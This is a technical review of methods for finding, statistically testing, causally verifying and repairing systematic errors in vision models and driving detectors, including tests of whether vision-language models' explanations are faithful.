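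The values of a and b are also estimates, which the researchers made by checking 60 images for each tag. With 60 images, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The corrected miss rate of 39% would be 42% if the true accuracy on tagged bicycles were 64%, and 37% if it were 76%.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the detector's error rate is the same whether or not the tagger was right. This is doubtful when the same conditions make both tasks hard. A vision-language model might recognise that a bicycle is partly hidden when a person covers a third of it, but miss the bicycle when the person covers most of it. The detector is likely to miss the mostly covered bicycle too.

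Suppose that, out of 1,000 bicycles, the tagger marks 200 as partly hidden and is right about 140 of them. It also overlooks 80 hidden bicycles among the other 800. The values of a and b are again 70% and 90%. The detector misses 30% of the tagged hidden bicycles, 70% of the untagged hidden ones, and 10% of the bicycles that are not hidden. The true miss rate for hidden bicycles is 98 out of 220, or about 45%. But the observed miss rates are 24% for tagged bicycles and 16% for untagged ones, and applying the formula to these rates gives an estimate of only 28% for hidden bicycles.

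The full version of the formula has extra terms to account for this problem. Using them requires measuring the detector's error rate separately for right and wrong tags, which takes much more hand labelling. The researchers left these terms out, although their own experiments indicated that the assumption does not always hold.

The test of the simpler version used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 human-labelled photographs of celebrities. The model under test had to recognise that each image showed a person, and it often answered "artifact" when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, and the estimate from CLIP's tags was 38% before the correction and 61% after it. For people in hats without a beard, the true rate was 51%, and the correction raised the estimate from 33% to 69%, moving it from 18 points too low to 18 points too high.

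The correction did help rank the weaknesses. Without it, the top result was people with hats and pale skin, a combination that relied on a tag CLIP handles badly. With the correction, the method discarded that result, and its top seven included the six worst slices according to human labels. It also included more false alarms further down the list. The researchers consider this acceptable because overestimating a weakness is safer than overlooking it, though a developer with a limited budget for new data may disagree.

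### Weaknesses reported for pedestrian detection

The researchers then applied the method to three models that find pedestrians. The first was an object detector tested on BDD100k, a set of road scenes that includes many at night. The second labels every pixel in an image and was tested on Cityscapes. The third does a similar task and was tested on RailSem19, a set of railway scenes. The researchers removed the smallest pedestrians because neither CLIP nor people could tag them reliably, then used CLIP to tag a cropped image of each remaining pedestrian.

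For each model, the table shows the largest slice among the five listed weaknesses. The average error rates follow from the differences the researchers report.

| Dataset | Tag | Corrected error rate | Average error rate | Share of these tags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | Not blurry | 12.6% | 5.7% | 48% |
| Cityscapes | Dark skin | 5.9% | 1.5% | 55% |
| RailSem19 | Young | 86.6% | 64.4% | 42% |

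The BDD100k result is the least reliable. All five weaknesses listed for this detector include the tag "not blurry", which was wrong about half the time. The opposite tag, "blurry", was right 71% of the time, so a + b − 1 is only 0.19. The correction therefore multiplies the observed difference between the two groups, including any chance variation, by about five. It would also be surprising if pedestrians were harder to detect in sharp images than in blurry ones.

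The worst slice on BDD100k was pedestrians who were occluded and not blurry, with a corrected error rate of 22.1%. The occlusion labels came from the dataset rather than from CLIP, so the link between errors and occlusion is more credible than the one with sharpness.

On Cityscapes, all five weaknesses include dark skin, and the rate reached 10.5% for adults with dark skin. A higher miss rate for pedestrians with dark skin would be a serious problem, but the tags can't show whether the rate is higher. In the hand check, only 55% of the pedestrians tagged as having dark skin had it. The images are also fairly grey. Shadow might make CLIP more likely to tag a pedestrian as having dark skin and also make the pedestrian harder for the model to find, which would violate the independence assumption. Human labels for these pedestrians would be a better basis for a conclusion.

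One RailSem19 result shows that the correction can fail outright. The researchers list an error rate of 100% for young pedestrians with dark skin, but they also list it as 46 percentage points above the average of 64.4%, which implies an estimate of about 110% before it was capped. The "young" tag was wrong 58% of the time and the "dark skin" tag 44% of the time, and the slice contained only 173 pedestrians.

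### Testing many descriptions at once

Even with perfect tags, a difference in error rates can arise by chance. The usual measure of this is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the condition had nothing to do with the errors. A developer can estimate it by shuffling labels. For example, if a detector misses 160 of 1,000 bicycles and 200 of the 1,000 are partly hidden, the developer assigns the 200 "hidden" labels at random, calculates the difference in miss rates between the labelled bicycles and the rest, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

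In this example, about 95% of the shuffles would give a difference of less than six percentage points, so an observed difference of 30 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 40 bicycles, eight of them hidden and six of them missed, about 8% of the shuffles would give a difference of 28 points or more.

Many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, but this threshold is meant for a single test. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that with eight independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%. GH-ESD proposed about a hundred descriptions on its benchmark, and HiBug2 proposed thousands.

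The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adjusts for the number of tests. The developer chooses what share of the reported findings may be false on average, for example 10%, and ranks the descriptions from the smallest p-value to the largest. The limit for each description is 10% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of descriptions. The developer finds the last description whose p-value is at or below its limit, and reports that one and all those ranked before it. If a developer tests ten descriptions and the last six have p-values above 0.2, none of those six is reported, because no limit is higher than 0.1.

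| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |

The fourth description would have passed an ordinary test at 0.05. If the developer had tested 100 descriptions and the other 96 had large p-values, the limits would be ten times lower and none of the four would pass. A developer therefore has to count every description tested, including those that looked uninteresting and were left out of the report.

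Engineers often think of descriptions one at a time, so they do not know in advance how many they will test. Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues built for tables of data such as census records, therefore uses a procedure called alpha-investing. The procedure starts with a fixed allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each significant finding adds to it.

Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size, which is the difference in average error divided by the typical spread of the individual errors. Without it, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant in a very large dataset. The margin in the performance gap serves the same purpose.

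### Shuffled labels and held-out data

A method called JANUS combines shuffled labels with a second check on separate data. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, used it to audit a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, not a vision model. But the method needs only a record of errors and a list of yes-or-no properties, so a developer could also use it on tagged images. It works as follows:

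1. Fix the list of properties before looking at the errors, and split the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. On the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between examples with and without each property.
3. Shuffle the yes-or-no labels of randomly chosen properties to create decoys, and calculate the same difference for each decoy.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is no more than 10%.
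5. Check the properties that pass on the held-out set. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction there and is at least ten percentage points.

The estimate in step 4 is

(L / K) × D / R,

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of real properties and decoys that pass the threshold. If there are ten properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and eight decoys pass, about (10 / 200) × 8 = 0.4 of the six findings would be expected to be false. That is 7%, so the threshold is acceptable.

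The held-out set matters because the largest difference in a long list is usually exaggerated by chance. In one analysis of 34 properties, the model's error rate for texts that contained many names and similar phrases was 36 percentage points lower on the discovery set, but only five points lower on the held-out set. The discovery-set p-value of 0.008 would be convincing for a single test, but it rose to 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for 34 tests.

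As with LADDER's hypotheses, the errors that suggested a description must not be used to test it, so both sets must exclude them. The developer should also split driving data by drive instead of by frame. Two hundred consecutive frames of one half-hidden bicycle are closer to one observation than to 200, and if some of them end up in each set, the held-out check is not a separate test.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had written with a known difficulty. Each question asked the model to find a code in a set of tables, and half required a longer chain of lookups. The model got 65% of the longer-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which involved the longer chain. On samples from two public benchmarks it confirmed none, although a search for the worst groups had found groups with error rates of up to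 93%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same held-out check gave the same results as JANUS on all three sets. In simulated audits where the errors were shuffled to remove any real patterns, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using more decoys reduced the number of false findings. Because JANUS showed no advantage, a developer with a fixed list of properties can use Benjamini–Hochberg instead.

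### What a small test can miss

Strict checks also reject real weaknesses. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. To measure power, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits in which one property truly raised the error rate from 40% to a higher figure. They used the same numbers of examples and properties as in the three real audits.

| Simulated audit | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference |
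|---|---|---|---|
| 160 examples, 10 properties | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| 150 examples, 7 properties | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| 115 examples, 41 properties | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

JANUS therefore missed a real difference of 15 percentage points at least nine times out of ten. Its power reached about 80% only for differences of 36 to 37 points in the first two audits and 46 to 47 points in the third. The public benchmarks may well contain differences of 15 points that the audits had almost no chance of confirming. Likewise, if a test on 150 bicycles does not confirm that a detector does worse in rain, this is very weak evidence that it does just as well in rain.

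A developer can estimate in advance how much data a held-out check needs. Let p be the error rate outside the slice, δ the true difference, c the smallest difference that the check accepts, and π the share of cases in the slice. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of held-out cases should be at least about

0.71 / (δ − c)² × [(p + δ)(1 − p − δ) / π + p(1 − p) / (1 − π)].

Suppose the detector misses 25% of partly hidden bicycles and 10% of the others, and the check requires a difference of ten percentage points. If one in five bicycles is partly hidden, the developer needs about 300 held-out bicycles for the check. If only one in 50 is, the developer needs about 2,700. The discovery step requires additional data, and the developer needs still more if some of the tags are wrong.

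The ten-point minimum difference also limits what the check can find. If the true difference were 12 points instead of 15, the developer would need about 1,700 bicycles, even with a fifth of them partly hidden. If it were eight points, more data would make the check less likely to confirm it, because the measured difference would settle below the minimum. The developer should choose the minimum before seeing the results, based on how much danger a difference of that size would create on the road.

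## Testing whether the described condition causes the failure

A description can pass every test of association and still name the wrong factor. Suppose a detector misses 28% of pedestrians at night and 13% by day. Suppose also that the road is wet in 60% of the night images and 10% of the day images, and that the detector misses 40% of pedestrians on wet roads and 10% on dry ones, whatever the time of day. Those figures fully account for the two miss rates:

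night: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

day: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

The detector does fail more often at night, but darkness makes no difference, and a better night camera would not help.

A confounder is a second factor that accompanies the described one and produces the failures, like distance in the earlier bicycle example. If the developer has recorded whether each road was wet, comparing dry nights with dry days makes the difference disappear. However, the night images may also be blurred or come from other roads, and a comparison can only account for recorded factors. It also needs images of each combination, because the developer cannot separate the two factors if every wet image was taken at night.

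Adjusting for a factor can also mislead. Cameras often use longer exposures in the dark, which blurs moving objects. This blur is part of how darkness causes misses, so comparing only equally sharp images would hide that part of the effect.

An intervention avoids much of this difficulty. The developer changes one condition in a scene, leaves the rest alone and runs the same detector on both versions. Over a set of scenes, the estimated effect is

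mean of [miss(scene with the condition) − miss(scene without it)],

where miss is 1 if the detector misses the object and 0 if it finds it. The road, the pedestrian and the camera are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference. The hard part is producing the second version.

### Generating new images from a description

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, presented an early method for image classifiers:

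1. Generate many images of one class from a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier is wrong.
2. Group the misclassified images and use a captioning model to describe each group.
3. Generate new images from the caption and measure the failure rate again.
4. Test the caption's sentences one at a time, then drop adjectives, to find a short description that still raises the failure rate.

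A caption counts as describing a failure if the classifier is wrong more often on images generated from the caption than on images generated from the class name alone. The test uses new images, so the errors that suggested the caption cannot inflate the result. The table shows three results for the classifier ResNet-50.

| Class and added description | Wrong label | Rate without the description | Rate with it |
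|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, "on a flower" | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "in a net" | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

The flower made the "bee" error about 500 times more common, but the error still occurred in fewer than 1% of images. The generated images were also easier than usual for the classifier, which failed on 0.48% of the generated flies, compared with 8% of the flies in its ordinary test set.

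This method changes the prompt, so anything the generator tends to draw along with a flower changes too. It might draw flies on flowers as hoverflies, which look like bees, or show the flies from closer up. The generator also drew the wrong object about 1.45% of the time, even for unambiguous prompts, so a small rise in the failure rate could come from the generator's errors.

Wiles and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other generators and with real photographs. With 30 images per prompt from DALL·E 2, adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to nine. With 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search, adding the flower raised that number from zero to two, and the number of crayfish labelled as chainlink fences rose from zero to four. The results for photographs are in the same direction as those for generated images, but a rise from zero to two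 could easily be chance.

Even when a condition raises the failure rate, another may matter more. When the team tested images of Persian cats walking in snow, the classifier labelled them as snow leopards five times as often as it did cats on a green background. The automatic search had missed this condition, probably because the generator rarely produces snow unless prompted.

### Changing one factor in a driving scene

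Editing an existing scene keeps more of it fixed. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to the 7,481 labelled KITTI training images, each at nine strengths from 0 to 1. The vehicles stay where they are, so the human labels remain valid. The fog depends on distance: the share of an object's light that still reaches the camera is

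exp(−0.06 × s × d),

where s is the strength of the fog and d the distance, which the team estimated from the image. Taking d in metres, half-strength fog lets through 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away and 30% from one 40 metres away.

The team ran three detectors on the same images and required an F1 score of at least 0.65 for vehicles.

| Condition | YOLO11s | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR-L |
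|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.699 |
| Half-strength fog and the strongest low light | 0.643 | 0.663 | 0.667 |

A developer cannot assume that a cause found in one detector applies to another. The detector with the best score in clear conditions was the only one that did not meet the requirement in dark fog. Across the 4,201 conditions tested, YOLO11s met the requirement in 3,007 and RT-DETR-L in 489. When the team predicted whether a detector would meet the requirement, 34.5% of predictions were wrong if they used another detector's results, compared with 0.95% if they used its own.

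The factors also act together. At a low-light strength of 0.875, YOLO11s met the requirement with fog at 0.375 but not at 0.5. A description such as "fails in fog" is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the fog density and the light level.

Testing every combination of three factors takes 729 runs per detector. Li and colleagues reduced this to about 69 by using a statistical model that estimates the untested scores and picks the next test that would remove the most uncertainty. In 188 of 190 trials, this kept both kinds of error (failing conditions predicted to pass, and passing conditions predicted to fail) within 5%. In the other two trials, the detector failed in only six conditions and thirteen conditions respectively, and the method missed one failing condition in each.

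A simulator also lets developers change the objects themselves. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) varied one parameter at a time in simulated pedestrian crossings. The detector failed systematically for children and did worse in fog, although the fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. In synthetic street scenes, *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) found errors that disappeared when an object's pose or size changed slightly. A description of only the vehicle type and the weather would be too broad for such an error.

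### When an edit changes something else

The main objection to these tests is that an edit may change more than the intended factor. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) includes a weather edit that also changed the positions and colours of vehicles. The wording of the instruction can also affect whether an edit works. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), the word "aged" made a face look older but "old" did not, while with a different starting prompt "old" worked and "aged" did not.

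In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "edits leakage" for unintended changes, such as the slight changes to an object's surroundings that can occur when its colour is edited. They use a mask to confine the edit to the object, then automatically discard poor images.

People can also check the edited images. *SparseWAM* (2026) created 400 pairs of driving images for each of four edits: removing the car ahead, adding a pedestrian, changing day to night and adding rain. Two annotators inspected every edited image to confirm that the edit was complete, the road and other road users were unchanged, and there were no noticeable artefacts. But a network may respond to small pixel patterns that annotators cannot see.

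A control edit addresses that problem. The developer uses the same tool to change something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a litter bin. If the detector's output changes just as often, the editing itself may explain the result.

A simulator can render both versions from the same scene data, which avoids most unintended changes. But the whole scene is then artificial, so a condition that causes failures in the simulator may make little difference on the road. The weather edits have a similar weakness, because a darkened daytime photograph may lack the headlight glare and sensor noise of a real night. Li and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to natural weather on new routes.

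Real recordings and edited scenes therefore complement each other, because edits control the many confounding factors in recordings, and recordings have real rather than artificial weather. If a detector does worse in fog in both, that is stronger evidence that fog is a cause than either result alone. If fog were not a cause, a confounder in the recordings and an artefact in the edits would both have to produce the same pattern.

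### Testing a model's explanation of itself

When a vision-language model explains its answer to a question about an image, the explanation may sound plausible without being faithful. Plausible explanations can persuade people that a wrong answer is right, especially if they can't see the image.

To reduce this effect, *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations on whether the details they mention are in the image and whether those details rule out other answers. Showing people a combined score made them 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the model was right. The scores do not test whether the model used the details in the explanation to reach its answer.

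Researchers at Mercedes-Benz developed a test that comes closer to this. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat the explanation as a hypothesis about the model:

1. Ask the model a question about an image, then ask it to explain its answer.
2. Use a language model to extract the visual concepts that the explanation cites.
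3. Use an image editor to change one of these concepts and leave the rest of the image alone.
4. Ask the same question about the edited image, and have a language model judge the new answer and explanation.

Each edit gets two marks. The answer mark, A, is 1 if the new answer is consistent with the edit, and the explanation mark, E, is 1 if the new explanation reflects it. Otherwise the mark is 0. With k concepts, the consistency score is

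(A₁ × E₁ + … + Aₖ × Eₖ) / k.

Suppose a model answers "doctor" and cites a stethoscope and a white coat. The editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones. The model now answers "sound engineer" and cites the headphones, so this edit scores 1 × 1 = 1. A second edit replaces the coat with a leather jacket. The answer changes, but the explanation still mentions a white coat, so this edit scores 1 × 0 = 0. The consistency score is 0.5.

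The team tested five models on 120 questions about everyday photographs.

| Model | Answer mark | Explanation mark | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed about a third of the tests. Scores also depend on the language model that extracts the concepts and judges the answers, which for these results was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same developer as Flash. With Qwen3-235B in that role, Flash's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The team made this comparison only for Flash, so its lead over the other models is uncertain. Changing the image editor made much less difference.

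The test also assumed that changing a cited concept should always change the output, but a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen should still recognise it without the headlights. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites what the editor removed. This version also checks automatically that each edit changes more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30% of those outside it, although the second limit still allows a lot of unintended change.

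Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 on 300 new tests, 80 of them about driving scenes. The team chose images where an edit was likely to matter, so these scores don't measure how often explanations are inconsistent in ordinary use.

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the model may not have detected the edit. A pass is even weaker evidence. Suppose a model recognises a doctor only by the hospital corridor behind her, but its explanation cites her stethoscope and coat. If the editor removes the stethoscope, the model still answers "doctor" and its explanation now cites only the coat. The model passes under the later rules, although it used neither the stethoscope nor the coat. Ding and colleagues therefore treat a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency.

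In these tests, the model explains its own answer. An outside model's explanation of another system's failure needs a different test. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives an outside model video of a collision and instructs it to simulate the planner's decision-making and name the cause. To test that explanation, a developer has to edit the scene and rerun the planner, because asking the outside model about the edited scene would show only whether it noticed the edit.

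### Driving models that explain their plans

Some end-to-end driving models generate a written rationale, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", before they output a path. The path may not depend on this rationale, so the rationale may not explain why the car acted as it did.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of such models with different inputs removed. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the quality of the planned paths, while leaving out the vehicle's own motion and route made them much worse. A version trained with neither images nor reasoning did at least as well as the full one. They suggest that the reasoning is a byproduct. But these versions were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether any one model's reasoning affects its path.

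Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly. They edited the reasoning of four existing models, kept the images the same and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can move the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = average shift after the edit − average shift after a paraphrase.

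Replacing Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision with a different one moved its path by 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, about five times as far. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any reasoning than on the content of that reasoning. Inserting a decision from another scene moved the path by 0.01 metres, while deleting the reasoning moved it by 0.45 metres.

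The team also edited the images to remove the object that the reasoning had cited. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

Finally, they checked whether unedited reasoning matched the direction of the path. When AutoVLA's reasoning stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on the same dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. Some of those mismatches may come from small moves within a lane on a curving road, where the path can end on the other side.

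AutoVLA's statements thus predicted its direction well, but inserting a different decision hardly changed its path. The statement and the path may both come from the same earlier computation, in which case the statement describes the action without causing it. Agreement between a model's reasoning and its output is therefore not enough to show faithfulness. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) also distinguish agreement from faithfulness in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They found that further training with rewards made vision-language models more accurate, but their answers contradicted their written reasoning more often.

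### Explanations from inside the model

Instead of editing an image, a developer can change a value inside the model. CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, does this with the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts. For each misclassified image, it sets a concept first to absent and then to present, and calculates

(1 − c) × KL(y₀, y) + c × KL(y₁, y).

Here c is the probability the model assigned to the concept, y is its original class prediction, and y₀ and y₁ are its predictions with the concept absent and present. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

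In an invented example, a model gives "medium size" a probability of 90% and "waterbird" a probability of 80%. Setting "medium size" to absent lowers "waterbird" to 30%, and setting it to present raises "waterbird" to 83%. The score is 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.003, or about 0.06, where 0.58 and 0.003 measure the two changes in the prediction. If the model had been 99% sure that the bird was medium-sized, the drop to 30% would have counted for only a tenth as much. The score can therefore understate a concept's effect when the model is confidently wrong about it.

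CB-SLICE keeps the highest-scoring concepts, groups the errors by them, and describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it. In the earlier example of land birds mistaken for waterbirds, the water in the background does not explain the errors on its own, because the model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. Someone looking at the images might still have blamed the water instead of the wrongly predicted size.

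The method can also show which part of the model went wrong. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it misread a 3 as a 2, so the concept was wrong. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but gave the wrong sum, because 90% of the pairs of 1s in the data were red and the pairs in this group were not. The first fault should be addressed with more varied examples of the digit 3, and the second with more pairs of 1s that are not red.

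The bird dataset alone has labels for 112 bird-part concepts. If a vehicle's detector is not a concept bottleneck model, the developer would have to train a second model that is, and the explanations would describe the second model's errors. The method also doesn't explain why the model predicted "medium size", though the lake in the background might have contributed.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a driving network that has no built-in concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They then edited images, for example by changing a traffic light, while keeping the vehicle's past motion and route the same, and recorded which features responded. In a separate test, they turned individual features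 up or down, which predictably changed the planned path's sideways position, curvature or braking.

If a feature responds to a red light and increasing its activation makes the car brake, researchers have evidence both that the light activates the feature and that the feature affects braking. An image edit alone tests only the overall effect of the light on braking. But a feature may behave differently when researchers push it beyond its normal range, and people still have to decide what it represents.

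### How far a causal claim can go

Suppose a developer wants to test the claim that a detector misses bicycles because a person partly hides them. The developer takes 100 scenes in which the detector missed such a bicycle and makes three edits to each. The results here are invented.

| Edit | Bicycles detected afterwards |
|---|---|
| Remove the person and fill in the rest of the bicycle | 70 |
| Replace the person with a grey shape of the same outline | 25 |
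| Change a litter bin elsewhere in the scene | 10 |

The litter bin is the control. It is needed because every scene starts with a miss, so an edit that disturbs the image at random can only add detections. Removing the person restored 60 more detections than the control, while the grey shape restored only 15 more. This suggests that covering the bicycle matters more than whether a person is what covers it. The developer should also add people in front of bicycles that the detector found, to see whether it then misses the bicycles. A remaining weakness is that the editor has to invent the hidden part of the bicycle when it removes the person, and may draw it more clearly than a camera would have recorded it.

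The developer could then write: "For this version of the detector, uncovering the bicycle restored detection in 70 of 100 scenes, compared with 10 after an unrelated edit." This supports the claim that the covering made a difference in many of those scenes. It does not show how many of the detector's misses on the road have this cause or that another detector would behave the same way.

It doesn't reveal the mechanism either. The detector may have failed to recognise the visible part of the bicycle, or it may have recognised the bicycle and then discarded its box for overlapping too much with the person's box. Many detectors delete overlapping boxes to avoid duplicates. More training images of partly hidden bicycles might fix the first fault, but the second calls for a change to the deletion rule. The developer can tell which fault occurred by checking whether the list of boxes contained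 the bicycle before the deletion step.

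## Using descriptions to repair models

A developer who knows which fault a description refers to can choose a repair. If a detector recognises half-hidden bicycles and then deletes their boxes, the developer changes the deletion rule. If it doesn't recognise them, the usual repair is to train it on more examples, which the description helps to find. This takes five steps:

1. Search a pool of images for matches to the description, or generate new images from it.
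2. Label the objects in these images, by hand or automatically.
3. Decide how much weight the images get in training.
4. Train the model further.
5. Test the new version on fresh examples of the slice and on everything else.

Mistakes in the early steps can undo the benefit of the repair. For example, if an automatic labeller also misses half-hidden bicycles, the new training data will mark them as background and train the detector to ignore them.

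### Early repairs

One of the first repairs of this kind selected images without using words. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that a model got right from those it got wrong. The classifier gave a direction in the embedding space along which images become harder for the model.

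They tested it on photographs in 20 broad classes, after removing most examples of one kind from each class, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. Adding the images that lay furthest in the hard direction improved accuracy on the rare kinds more than adding random images or images on which the model had low confidence. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The caption that best matched each direction named the rare kind in 80% of the classes, but the team did not use captions to select the images. They needed captions only when they had no pool of extra images, and they then gave the captions to an image generator to produce training data.

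Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, used sentences in place of images. Their method, DrML, works on classifiers that take CLIP vectors as input. Such a classifier can take the vector of a sentence as well as that of an image, so the team could test it on "a photo of a gull in a forest" without having the photograph. To repair the classifier, they wrote many sentences about the slices where it failed and continued training it on the sentences' vectors.

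The table shows the classifier's accuracy on bird photographs. In the training data, most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. The table includes two methods that need no descriptions. JTT ("just train twice") trains a model, then trains it again with more weight on the images it got wrong. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high errors, but people must first label the groups.

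| Slice | Before | DrML | JTT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

JTT did slightly better than DrML on the weakest slice and worse on the other three. Sentences are useful mainly because they can cover conditions for which a developer has no images, but they can also raise false alarms. In a test with coloured shapes, the accuracy predicted from sentences was 50% on pink triangles, but the classifier was right on 99% of the actual images. The team adds that texture and orientation are hard to put into words.

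*AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) automates most of the process for driving data. The system uses captions to identify objects that a detector doesn't handle, retrieves matching images with a text query, labels them automatically and retrains the detector. People then check the retrained detector's output on new scenarios proposed by ChatGPT.

The detector's average precision on object types that were new to it was 12.0 out of 100, compared with 10.1 without the retrieval step and 24.1 with full human labelling. Average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Text queries were also much better than image similarity at retrieving the right images (54.5% compared with 18.9%). But a query for a type of object is easier to match than a query for a bicycle behind a person, because CLIP-style models handle spatial relations badly.

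The supplement to *AIDE* (2024) also shows why it matters how training images are weighted. People correcting the detector's mistakes produce only a few dozen labelled images. If 30 of these are mixed with 3,000 automatically labelled images and the training program samples them all equally, the corrections make up about 1% of the training.

### Extra data chosen by tags

Adding training data usually improves a model whatever the data shows, so a fair test needs a comparison with the same amount of randomly chosen data. *HiBug2* includes this comparison. The team found the tag combinations on which a model did worst, added images with those tags to the training data and tested the model on separate images. The scores below are averages over five runs, on each task's usual scale from 0 to 1.

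| Extra data | Classifying bears | Estimating poses | Detecting cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| Chosen by HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| Chosen by HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

In the bear task, random images gave 63% of the improvement that HiBug2's images gave. In the detection task they gave only about an eighth, so the choice of images mattered much more. Random images control for the amount of data but not for its difficulty. The tags might have helped simply by selecting hard images, in which case the same number of high-error images chosen without tags would have worked as well.

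### The bicycle repair

Zhang and colleagues used GH-ESD to repair a detector, Faster R-CNN, with the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". As a baseline, they trained the detector further in the ordinary way on 3,252 COCO training images that contained bicycles. For the repair guided by the description, they used the same images but marked those that probably contained a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and adapted GroupDRO to give the marked images more weight.

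| Version | Average precision on bicycles | Average recall on bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary further training | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Weighted by the description | 33.6 | 47.1 |

Differences other than the sentence may have contributed to the five-point gap between the two repairs. The learning rate, which sets how far the model changes at each training step, was five times higher in the weighted version. Ordinary training at that higher rate might also have gained more than 1.4 points.

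The weights raise another question. The team sorted objects into groups by their class and by whether the image was marked. Each group u started with the same weight q, which the program updated after every step:

q(u) ← q(u) × exp(η × L(u)),

where L(u) is the average loss (the training error) in the group. The program then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 1, a single step with η = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.525 and 0.475. But the team set η to 0.00001. At that setting, the same two groups would reach only 0.505 and 0.495 after the roughly 2,000 steps of the whole training run.

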